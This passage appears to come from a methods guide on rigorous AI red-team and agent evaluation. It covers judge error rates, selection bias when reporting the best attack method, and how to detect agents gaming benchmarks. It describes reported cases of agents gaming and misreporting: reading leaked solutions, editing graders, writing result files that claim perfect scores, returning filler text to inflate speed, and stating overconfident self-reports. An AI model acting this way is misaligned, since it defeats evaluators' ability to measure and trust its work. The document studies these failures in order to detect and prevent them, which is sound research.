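
A second judge can make the search more efficient because its disagreements with the first help locate the difficult cases. In Wan and colleagues' study, eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and unanimously accepted ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 real successes. A team could label all the disputed responses and a random sample of the rest, then weight each group by its size. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend labelling both disagreements and a representative sample of the full set.

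The team should then report error rates separately for each attack and target. This requires many labels, since eight attacks on three models make 24 combinations, and 100 labels for each would mean 2,400. If the team can't collect that many, it should prioritize the combinations behind its main claim. Using more labellers helps, but the team needs to check them too. Schwinn and colleagues required theirs to pass a ten-question quiz, then reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

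Re-scoring the same saved responses shows whether the judge is consistent. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest changing the responses in ways that shouldn't affect the score, such as new formatting. In a separate experiment, three small models rated the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone lowered the average ratings by 0.44, 0.86 and 1.95 points. The same method would work for harmfulness ratings. Deliberately bad inputs can also reveal errors. Limbach and colleagues found that one published judge, Aegis, counted empty responses as successes, and that two versions of Llama Guard gave high harm scores to gibberish.

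The judge that guides a search shouldn't also give the reported score. Limbach and colleagues used StrongREJECT to train their attack model, then re-scored its results with the HarmBench classifier. Against the Llama 3 model with an added defence, training raised the number of successes on 40 held-out requests from 10 to 29 according to StrongREJECT, but only from 20 to 24 according to the HarmBench classifier. Against the ordinary Llama 3 model, StrongREJECT counted a rise from 20 to 32, while the HarmBench classifier counted 35 both before and after training.

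The researchers conclude that the improvement persists across most targets. This is a fair conclusion about its direction, but its size is much less certain. Training may have taught the attack model to exploit StrongREJECT, or it may have made mildly harmful answers more specific, which would raise StrongREJECT's score without changing the HarmBench verdict. Human labels for the same 40 requests would help distinguish these explanations.

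Using the same language model to guide an attack and judge its final result doesn't always inflate the score. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the model used for both counted 31 of 150 cases as successes, while the independent classifier counted 69. But without the classifier's result, readers couldn't have checked for inflation.

### When two judges share the same mistakes

A second language model may be a poor check on the first, because both may have learned from similar text and may be fooled by the same answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite some evidence for this, a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm. If two such different judges can share a mistake, two language models can too.

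Schwinn and colleagues' results also support this. They gave four other judges a subset of the responses that StrongREJECT had passed, half of them harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that they would be unreliable at catching StrongREJECT's mistakes. They could still be more accurate in an ordinary run, because the subset left out the easy refusals that StrongREJECT had rejected.

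Even unanimous verdicts can be wrong. Wan and colleagues' human labels include 48 successes, of which 39 were among the disputed responses and nine were among those on which all eight judges agreed. But the judges unanimously accepted ten responses, so the human must have labelled at least one of those ten a failure.

A team can measure how much two judges' mistakes overlap. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 20 of 200 responses that people have labelled as failures. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly pass about two of the same responses, so requiring agreement would cut the false-positive rate from 10% to about 1%. If both pass 12 of the same responses, the rate falls only to 6%. The team should then use 6% in its corrections and also measure how many real successes it loses by requiring agreement.

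A second language-model judge is still worth using if it shares only some of the first judge's mistakes, and it costs little to run on saved responses. The team can check the responses on which the two judges disagree, but a person still needs to read a random sample of those on which they agree.

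## Reporting the best of many results without inflating it

Even with a perfect judge, a team can inflate its result by testing many methods and reporting the best one. Suppose it tests 100 attack methods, each on its own random sample of 40 goals, and every method has a true success rate of 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/40), or about 7 points, so some methods will score 60% and others 80% by luck. The highest of 100 independent scores will average about 88%, which is 18 points too high. (That figure treats the scores as normally distributed. An exact calculation with whole goals gives 17.)

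This is selection bias. Each score is a fair estimate of its own method, but the highest score is likely to belong to a method that got lucky. The usual confidence interval doesn't help, because it assumes the team chose the method before seeing the scores. For a winner that scored 35 out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 94%, which excludes the true rate.

The expected excess is the standard error multiplied by a number that grows slowly with the number of methods: about 1.2 for five methods, 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for 100. With a true rate of 70%, this gives:

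| Methods tried | 40 goals | 100 goals | 400 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 7 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 11 points | 6 points |

### Why shared goals reduce the bias

Teams usually test every method on the same goals, and the methods tend to succeed and fail on many of the same ones. Suppose all 100 methods succeed on 24 of the 40 goals, all fail on eight, and each has an even chance on each of the other eight. Every method still has an expected success rate of 70%, but luck can affect only eight goals, so the best score will average about 78% instead of 88%.

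If ρ is the correlation between the methods' scores, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The correlation reduces only the bias from choosing a winner. If the 40 goals are unusually easy, every method's score will be too high, and comparing the methods with each other won't reveal it.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this inflation in their own software, which searches for the best machine-learning model for a dataset. The software had scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the highest score, which inflated accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. That is about a fifth of what a standard formula for independent scores predicted, because the candidates were all scored on the same test data.

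Large test sets also help. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) calculates that researchers could score 257,397 image classifiers on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet benchmark and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The calculation assumes an accuracy of about 76% and models chosen without looking at earlier scores. The number would be higher if the calculation also accounted for similarity between the models. Red teams with 40 goals can compare far fewer results reliably.

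### How much of a winner's lead is real

Methods usually differ in quality, so the winner's lead over the average is partly real and partly luck. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 7 points, about a third of the lead is real (25/(25 + 49)). A method that scores 20 points above the average would then be about 7 points better than average.

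Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. They also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop selected on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis with 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the top-scoring rewrite's lead over the others in its round remained on other data, depending on the setting.

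Selection can also change which method appears to win. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared an evolutionary search with a random search for reward signals to use in training. The evolutionary search's best candidate scored 0.707, and the random search's scored 0.610. The researchers then re-scored three finalists from each search with new random seeds. All three evolutionary finalists scored lower and all three random-search finalists scored higher, which put the random search ahead by 0.632 to 0.596. Selection bias would explain the drops but not the rises, and the paper suggests that the new seeds may have differed in some other way. The researchers also used the new scores to pick the final winners, so these scores are slightly inflated too.

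### How much selection could explain in Claudini

*Claudini*, the study in which coding agents search for attack algorithms, is a useful test case because it reports the best of many methods on only 40 queries. During the search, the agent optimised its methods against one harmful query, with a fixed budget of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per test. For the final comparison, the researchers used 40 other queries and allowed every method 300 times as much computation per attack. The second of the two 100-round runs could not access the first run's findings.

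| Method reported | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 33% to 62% |
| Best of run 1 | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Best of run 2 | 32 of 40 | 80% | 65% to 90% |

The agent never saw the 40 queries, so selection bias could enter only when the researchers picked each run's best method.

A harsh test is to assume that the agent achieved nothing, so that all 100 new methods had a true rate of 47.5%, and that their scores were independent. The best would then score about 67% on average, so selection could account for about 20 of the 32.5 points between the best earlier method and the best new one. But only about one in 400 such experiments would produce a best score of at least 32 of 40 (80%), so selection alone is a poor explanation for the whole gain. Many of the agent's methods are also small variations on one another, so their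 scores are probably correlated and the bias is probably smaller.

The result looks weaker if the earlier method scored low by chance. If its true rate was 62%, the top of its interval, the best of 100 new methods that were no better would score about 81%. This explanation is less plausible than it sounds, because all the methods faced the same queries, and queries that were unusually hard for the earlier method were probably hard for the new ones too. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the gain is about 13 to 52 points, before any allowance for selection. Query-by-query results would allow a better estimate.

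The paper also doesn't report how many methods were scored on the 40 queries. It generally describes every method as going through a held-out test, but in another experiment only about ten of roughly 100 versions were validated. If only ten methods were scored here, each with a true rate of 47.5%, the highest score would average only 60%, and selection would explain much less.

Two other discrepancies make the first run harder to interpret. The results table reports 100 iterations, while an appendix lists 189 versions. The table also reports a 75% success rate for the run's best method, while the appendix reports 40%, which would put it below the best earlier method. The 40% may be left over from an earlier draft, but the first run supports the second run only if the 75% is correct.

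### Tuning the baselines

Some of the gain may come from unequal tuning, which is a separate problem from luck. The agent spent 100 rounds adjusting its methods, but the paper reports no tuned versions of the earlier methods in this test. A held-out set can't correct for unequal tuning, because a well-tuned method really does perform better than a badly tuned one.

A different experiment in the paper shows how much tuning can matter. The task was to make a model produce random strings of text, and the score was a loss, where lower is better. The researchers automatically tuned 25 earlier methods for 100 rounds each. Tuning lowered the average loss of I-GCG, the best earlier method in the final comparison, from 3.43 to 2.51 on held-out strings. The best agent-written methods reached 1.85, so tuning alone closed more than half of the gap. Tuning may not close the same fraction of the gap in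 success rates on the safety filter, but a fair comparison there would include tuned baselines. *Claudini* urges researchers to make such comparisons.

Tuning can also fit the training goals too closely. The tuned baselines kept improving on the training strings while their results on validation strings stalled. Tuning one earlier method improved its results on the model used for tuning but raised its average loss across five models from 4.47 to 6.03. The agent's improvements carried over to validation strings. But the agent worked against three models in turn, while the automatic tuning used only one, so the agent had a better chance of finding methods that generalise.

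Giving each method the same number of trials is only part of equal tuning. The trials should also use the same models, goals and amount of computation, and the team should choose each baseline's settings by the same rule it uses for its own method.

### Training, selection and final sets

The remedy for selection bias is to choose the winner on one set of goals and measure it on another. A team with 200 goals might divide them like this:

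| Set | Goals | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 60 | Guides the search and the tuning |
| Selection | 60 | Picks one method from each search and one setting for each baseline |
| Final | 80 | Produces the published rates |

The selection set is necessary because the training score may be a very poor guide to which method is best. In the first *Claudini* run, the versions with the lowest training losses had gamed the test, so choosing by training score would have picked one of them. A selection set would have exposed them without using up the final test set. Near-duplicate goals should go into the same set, or the final test will partly repeat the training.

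The team then scores the chosen methods on the final set once. If it dislikes the result, changes the attack and tries again, the final set has become a second selection set, and the team needs new goals for the final test. After a software fault, the team can rerun the test on the same goals, provided that it decides to do so without regard to the score and reports both attempts.

Testing on separate goals removes the bias on average but leaves ordinary sampling error. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tested stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including a check on a second half of the questions. Over a whole run, none reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher. The unused questions mattered more for honest reporting than the acceptance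 rule did.

A small bias can still affect close comparisons. Zhang and Zhao's software had beaten two competitors on 59.4% of a group of datasets. After they moved the selection to separate data and enforced equal computing limits, it won on 34.3%. The selection rule had inflated accuracy only slightly, but it accounted for 4.8 points of the drop because many datasets were nearly tied. Most of the rest came from computing time, since the software had used a median of 120 seconds against a nominal limit of 60. Fixing only the data splits would have left most of the false lead in place.

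The report should also give the number of variants tried, including abandoned ones and those that differ only in their settings. With that number, a reader can estimate the possible bias even if the team had too few goals to split into three sets. The number is only a rough guide, because trying 100 small changes to one method gives less chance of a lucky high score than trying 100 unrelated methods.

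Finally, the team should repeat the entire search several times and report every result. Suppose five runs produce methods that score 52%, 58%, 61%, 66% and 79% on the final set. Someone planning a single run should expect about 63%, the average. Reporting only the 79% would reintroduce selection bias, because the team would be picking the best run. *Claudini* deserves credit for reporting two runs, but two are too few to show how much results vary between runs.

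### Reporting every configuration

An attack with adjustable settings is really a family of attacks, and its best setting may be much stronger than the rest for reasons that have nothing to do with luck. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, recommend publishing the success rate for every setting tested, together with two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and the average rate, divided by the best:

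VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

Union Coverage is the share of goals on which at least one setting succeeds. An attack that rewrites requests over several rounds was tested on 100 requests, using three instruction templates with one, two and three rounds each. Against the open-weight model Mistral-7B, the best of these nine settings succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, which gives a VSM of 0.425. With three rounds each, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of requests. A second attack with 36 settings had a best rate of 81%, an average of 15.9%, a VSM of 0.80 and a Union Coverage of 100%.

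These gaps are too large to be mostly noise, but they depend on which settings the researchers include. The 39.7% is an average over searches of different lengths. With three rounds for every template, the average is 59% and the VSM falls to 0.14. In the second attack, which encodes the request, the six strongest settings all leave all 26 letters unchanged. By the paper's definition, these settings don't encode anything, so the 81% is weak evidence about the encoding. A matched baseline of plain requests would be more informative than the average.

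Union Coverage also needs a matched baseline because it gives each request 36 chances to succeed. Trying the best setting 36 times might have produced some of the rise from 81% to 100%. The judge also has 36 chances to make a mistake on each request, so even a 1% false-positive rate could produce false successes on 30% of requests. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that selects among responses.

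Maple and colleagues accept that the best rate should be reported because a real attacker would use the best setting, but they argue that a defender also needs to know about requests on which only other settings succeed. They add that a team that has already run the variants can publish these figures with little extra work. The best rate still needs to be confirmed, because even an attacker who picks the highest of 36 noisy scores should expect a lower success rate on new goals.

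### Private variants on a leaderboard

Leaderboards can have the same problem if developers test several versions and publish only one. Chatbot Arena rates models using votes from users, who choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Developers could withhold the scores of variants they didn't release.

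To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. They were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The difference is ordinary statistical noise, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects, because the confidence intervals overlap. But a developer who can publish the higher of two ratings benefits from that noise. If the published ranges of roughly ±21 points are 95% intervals, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high.

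The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found large gains from private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on LMArena's leaderboard.

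New votes correct for luck in a winner's rating because they are cast after the selection. If the old votes still count, the correction is gradual, and adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would remove only half of the bias. New votes can't remove the advantage of choosing the best of several variants that really differ. LMArena considers this advantage legitimate because testing several variants helps developers find their best model. That defence is fair if users only want to know which released model people prefer. But a developer that tests 27 variants can also pick the one that best suits the leaderboard's voters, which gives it an advantage over a similarly skilled rival that tests only one.

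Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time, but the operators adopted neither proposal. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets developers test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If they release a model tested this way, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. This addresses scores inflated by luck, but someone comparing two developers still can't see how many variants each one tried.

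## Keeping an AI agent from gaming the score

An AI agent can raise its score by interfering with the test. A model that answers a fixed list of questions can change its score only by giving different answers. An agent can run programs and open and often edit files on a computer that may also hold parts of the evaluation. If it can read those parts, it may find the answers. If it can run the scorer, it can keep trying variations until one passes. If it can edit the scorer or the results file, the final score may be unrelated to its work.

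Evaluators can't remove all of this access, because agents need some of it to do the work honestly. An agent that fixes a bug has to run tests, and one that trains a model has to measure whether the model has improved.

### What agents have done

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of its own past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who described the search in late 2025, use "evaluation cheating" to mean much the same thing as metric gaming. According to CAISI's *Background* to the review, whether a solution counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, so a solution can invalidate the measurement even if the agent broke no stated rule.

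*Aligning Autoresearch* provides more examples in HackBench, a collection of transcripts in which agents gamed machine-learning research tasks. The table groups cases from both sources by how the agent raised its score.

| How the score rises | CAISI's logs | HackBench |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds leaked answers | Looked up walkthroughs, or newer versions of the code it had to fix | Added the held-out test data to the training data |
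| It exploits a loose metric | Crashed a server instead of using the security flaw under test | Returned filler text during a speed test, raising the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second |
| It alters the scorer | Disabled checks so that the tests passed | Changed the grader to keep the best random seed instead of the average |
| It reports its own measurements | – | Wrote result files that claimed a perfect score |

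CAISI gives the share of logs in which cheating led to a successful solution. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, it was at least 0.3%. On the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of logs involved leaked answers and 0.2% involved gaming the grader. The highest figure, at least 4.8%, came from an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. These are shares of all logs, so cheating can account for a larger share of the successes. If agents solved 20% of the tasks, for example, 4.8% of all logs would be almost a quarter of the successes. The logs also cover different models and numbers of runs, so the percentages can't show which benchmark is easiest to game.

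Other studies report much higher rates because they count different things. *BenchShield* (2026) found gaming in 314 of 456 agent transcripts (69%). In *BAITBENCH*, which puts an optional shortcut in each task, the average rate stayed above 50% even after the researchers told agents not to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds detectable shortcuts to 89 command-line tasks. Its software flags only real uses of a shortcut, but it can't detect shortcuts that nobody planted, so its rates are lower bounds too. Tests with planted shortcuts measure how often agents take an easy opportunity, not how much gaming inflates scores on an ordinary benchmark.

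An agent may also try to game a test and fail. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran nine coding models three times on each of 20 difficult programming tasks. The test environment had no network access, and Gui had removed every later version of the code, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one, mostly on the hardest tasks. The scores alone would not have shown this. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The agents also couldn't edit any code, which may have made searching more attractive than in ordinary work.

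### One set of runs, three results

Once a team has found gamed runs, it has to decide how to score them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Its estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those runs:

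| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a handful of runs can change the estimate a lot. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

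Suppose an agent attempts 25 short tasks and 25 long ones. It games one short task, which it passes, and 11 long tasks, of which it passes nine.

| Treatment of the 12 gamed runs | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 16 of 25 (64%) | 4 of 25 (16%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Discard | 16 of 24 (67%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Keep the recorded score | 17 of 25 (68%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

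The choice hardly affects the success rate on the short tasks but more than triples it on the long ones. Discarding tends to inflate the rate if agents mostly game the hardest tasks, as Gui found, because it excludes hard cases.

Counting gamed runs as failures is a sensible default for measuring how often the agent solves tasks within the rules. It may understate what the agent can do, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. In the example, the agent's success rate without shortcuts could be from 40%, if it could have solved none of the 12 tasks properly, to 64%, if it could have solved them all. Narrowing this range requires closing the loophole and running those tasks again.

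A report should therefore publish the result under every treatment of cheating runs, along with the number of those runs, how many passed and which tasks they came from. METR published all three estimates, which is much more informative than the 11.3-hour estimate alone. But it didn't say how many runs involved cheating, so readers can't tell how many runs account for the difference between 11 and 270 hours. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a report should include both.

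### Repairing a leak

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, discovered a leak because one of its scores was suspiciously high. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that one training run of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. The new score of about 64% would have put the model first on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agent had found the correct solutions in the projects' later version history, which was still in the test files.

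Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says all four of its agent benchmarks were open to gaming through leaked version history or web searches. Poolside removed the leaked history and used the repaired files for all the scores it measured. Afterwards, it ran a cheating detector on every evaluation run of both models and also had people review runs. It reports that it "did not find significant reward hacking" (another name for gaming).

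This is a good procedure, but the result is hard to check without counts. Poolside doesn't say how many runs the detector flagged, how many runs people read, or how much gaming would have counted as significant. It would be more useful to report, for example, that the detector flagged 37 of 2,000 runs, and that reviewers read all 37 plus a random 100 of the others and confirmed six cases.

Laguna M.1's published score on SWE-Bench Pro is 49.2%, about 15 points below the suspicious score. The two scores may come from different versions of the model, so the leak doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference. The comparison with rival models is also uneven. Poolside mostly took the rivals' scores from other developers' announcements, and those developers may have used the leaky files. But Poolside had fixed some unreliable test environments, which could have helped its own models.

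### Why the agent's account is not a record

Agents usually describe their work as they go, but those descriptions are not a substitute for a log. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) tested how accurate such statements are using Contexto, a word game in which they could check nearly all of them. The game hides a word and ranks every valid guess by how similar it is to the hidden one. Language models proposed guesses and stated the chance that each would rank in the top 100. Most of the 200 runs used an evolutionary search, which keeps the best guesses and asks the model for variations on them.

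The runs produced 12,249 self-reports, and the researchers could grade 11,976 of them. All three models in the evolutionary searches were far too confident:

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 |

For example, when the hidden word was "fever", a model gave its proposal an 80% chance of reaching the top 100, but its best guess ranked 5,053rd.

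The study tested small models that made forecasts before they saw the result, so it doesn't show that agents lie about finished work. It also found that confidence can carry some information. Gemma was the best of the three at assigning higher confidence to its better guesses, even though its stated chances were the furthest from its results. A team could use stated confidence to decide what to check first, but not as a substitute for checking.

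The search also did not make the reports more accurate over time. It selected for good guesses, and Pan and colleagues found no sign that it also selected for honest confidence. The models' explanations were no more reliable as evidence of what drove the search. When the researchers replayed 754 steps and replaced the explanation inherited from the previous guess with unrelated text, filler or nothing, they detected no effect on the next guesses.

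An agent's report on its finished work needs the same caution. METR notes that GPT-5.6 Sol showed a tendency to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour, based on METR's own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared. In *BAITBENCH*, however, agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in a large majority of the cases where they cheated. An admission is therefore worth investigating, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat. If an agent writes that all 40 tests passed, the record should be the test program's output, saved by software that the agent can't edit.

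### Putting the scorer out of reach

The most direct safeguard is to score the agent's work in an environment the agent can't access. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses two scorers for each task. One is in the agent's workspace, where the agent can read it and, in some tasks, edit it. The other runs in a container (an isolated software environment) and recalculates the score on data the agent never had.

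If the scorer in the workspace gives an agent 92% and the isolated scorer gives it 61%, the score to publish is 61%. The gap is a reason to read the transcript, but it doesn't prove tampering, since overfitting can also cause a gap.

The second calculation has to use separate code as well as a separate machine. HackBench's examples of altered scorers include changes to software the scorer relies on. A clean scorer that loads such files from the agent's workspace will repeat the error. The team should copy over only the agent's finished work and get everything else from a version saved before the run. If the log also keeps what the scorer used and produced, outsiders can repeat the calculation later.

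Isolation prevents an agent from altering the scorer or supplying its own results, but it does much less to prevent the other two kinds of gaming, exploiting a flawed scorer and copying solutions. If a scorer counts a crashed server as a successful attack, it will still do so when the agent is isolated. Hidden tests usually won't catch a copied solution either, because it is usually correct.

This may be why held-out tests sometimes reveal little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting gaming on programming problems and checked them against human review. A language-model judge worked very well in clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

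A leak in the test can also be hard to detect from scores alone. In another experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch*, an agent wrote benchmarks for other models but left answers in files they could read. The models therefore scored close to the maximum, as they would have on a test that was too easy. A language-model reviewer found the leak by reading the files.

### Limiting the network

Blocking the internet removes one source of leaked answers. CAISI's *Background* cites an earlier case in which Scale AI, a company that also runs evaluations, found agents looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of those benchmarks, the agents' performance fell by about 15%.

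Blocking all network access is often impractical. Adams and colleagues point out that many tasks require a download or an online service, and that searching the web is part of the work they want to measure. They tried blocking only GitHub, which hosts most of the original projects. This worked fairly well for benchmarks built from those projects, but the test software needed GitHub too, and agents could still look for solutions on other sites. The team also wanted to know about the agents' failed searches, so it began logging every network request.

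Limiting network access cannot remove what a model memorised in training. Gui counts a memorised solution as honest work, which is fair when judging the agent's behaviour. But a score that depends on memory is weak evidence of how well the agent would handle a new problem.

### Reading the transcripts

Some forms of gaming are visible only in the record of what the agent did. BenchShield found that agents often did legitimate work first and exploited a weakness midway, so neither inspecting the starting files nor checking the final answer would have caught them. It also found that transcripts alone may not be enough. Some agents tried to exploit features that the scorer ignored, and reviewers could tell that these attempts had no effect only because they still had the scorer's output.

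Reading a small sample of transcripts works poorly when gaming is rare. If 0.3% of runs are gamed, someone who reads 50 transcripts has an 86% chance of seeing none of them, and would need to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At the 4.8% rate from CVE-Bench, 50 transcripts would probably include at least one gamed run. CAISI therefore recommends software that helps people review more transcripts, and asks evaluators to share how they did the review. In CAISI's own tool (CAISI, 2025), three language models read each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10 that it contains cheating. People checked the cases with an average rating of at least 5 before CAISI reported them.

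Automated reviewers still miss a lot of gaming in long transcripts. HackBench tests whether they can find the exact commands involved in gaming across 169 transcripts with a median length of over a million characters. The median transcript has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the gaming. Claude Opus 5, the best of eight models, found 73% of the gaming commands on average, and 70% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69%, but only 55% of its flags were correct.

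Only 41 of HackBench's 169 transcripts contain gaming that happened naturally. In the other 128, a language model inserted it into an honest run. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for the natural cases, so the benchmark probably lacks cases that model tends to overlook, and the results may be somewhat too favorable. HackBench also can't show how often a reviewer would accuse an honest agent, because every transcript contains gaming.

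A more basic limit, according to Adams and colleagues, is that their detectors catch only the kinds of gaming the team already knows about, so the team still reads samples of ordinary runs.

### A periodic audit by a fresh agent

During a long automated search, a team may not want to wait until the end to look for gaming. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, bring in an auditing agent after every ten rounds, without the accumulated context of the search. The audit covers four questions:

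- Do separate findings combine into something larger?
- Did any result come from gaming the score?
- Which areas has the search neglected?
- Are its hypotheses any good?

A fresh agent is less likely to accept earlier mistakes without question, but this one isn't fully independent. It reads the search's summary of its findings and recent reflections, so it can miss anything they leave out. It also runs on the same language model as the agent running the search and may share its blind spots. An auditor with access to the raw log and a different model would be a stronger check.

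Gaming can also go on for several rounds before an audit finds it. If an audit after round 30 finds that the agent began gaming in round 23, the team has to rescore those eight rounds and identify any later work that built on them.

### False alarms and unusual solutions

When gaming is rare, most of a detector's flags may be wrong, the same problem a judge has when successes are rare. If ten of 1,000 runs involve gaming, a detector that catches nine of them but flags 2% of the honest runs will flag about 29 runs, about 20 of them honest. If the team counts every flagged run as a failure without reading it, the false flags may distort the score more than the gaming did.

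*FrogNano* (2026) checks for gaming in two stages. Simple rules flag suspicious runs, and a language-model judge then looks for false alarms among them. The judge is told that most flagged runs are innocent, which should reduce false accusations but also makes it more likely to dismiss a real case when the evidence is thin. The team should therefore check a sample of the dismissed runs.

The same action can also be cheating in one task and ordinary work in another. Gui treats a routine look through a project's full history as honest, even if it reveals later changes, because engineers do this all the time. Gui puts searching installed software for a newer copy of the code in the most serious category. But two of the 20 tasks are about software packages and linked libraries, and an honest engineer might have good reason to inspect installed software in those tasks.

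The judge therefore needs to know the rules of the particular task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gives its judge the exact task instructions, the list of submitted files and the results of earlier mechanical checks. The rules should also be clear to the agent. Adams and colleagues changed their prompts to explicitly forbid copying solutions, which reduced gaming but did not end it. The effect of such instructions varies widely. Agents in the preliminary experiments for HackBench rarely gamed a task when the instructions forbade it, but a similar warning lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points in *BAITBENCH*. Even when a ban has little effect, gaming can no longer be blamed on unclear instructions.

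Some cases are hard to judge even with clear rules. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to reproduce an image-rendering program. It searched for similar problems and found a well-known program that had inspired the task but wasn't the solution. The researchers decline to call this cheating outright, since good engineers also look for related problems that someone has already solved. *Aligning Autoresearch* describes another case, in which METR studied agents that were trying to train a small language model as fast as possible. Some stopped training the moment they reached the target. METR needed help from the benchmark's maintainer to separate such fragile gains from legitimate improvements.

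A reviewer can help identify gaming by asking whether the agent's method would still work under a different scorer that properly measured the same thing. A strange but valid algorithm would still pass, while filler text in a speed test would fail as soon as someone checked the content. This question doesn't settle cases of copying, where the reviewer has to ask whether the agent used information the task was supposed to withhold.

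Reviewers should answer both questions before they know how their decision will affect the score, and they should be able to mark a run as disputed. If an agent has 20 clean passes and three disputed ones in 50 runs, the team can report a range of 40% to 46% and publish the three disputed transcripts. The team should also judge whether a run is valid separately from whether the agent is to blame. An agent that crashed a server when nobody had told it not to may have done nothing wrong, but its success still doesn't show that it can exploit the security flaw.

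## Logging human intervention

The people who operate a pipeline can also change its result by restarting searches, editing prompts and correcting labels, often without leaving a trace in the attempt log. A manual intervention is any human action during or after a run that changes what the pipeline generates, scores, excludes or reports.

| Intervention | Good reason for it | How it can mislead if unreported |
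|---|---|---|
| Restarting a stuck search | The software has hung | Failing searches get extra chances |
| Editing a prompt or candidate | It contains an error | The method gets credit for a person's idea |
| Switching targets | The search is over-fitting to one model | The team abandons a model on which the method was doing badly |
| Stopping early | Cost, safety or an outage | The run ends while the score is high |
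| Relabelling a response | The judge made a mistake | The team checks only the labels it dislikes |
| Dropping a run | Something contaminated it | The team looks harder for faults in bad runs |
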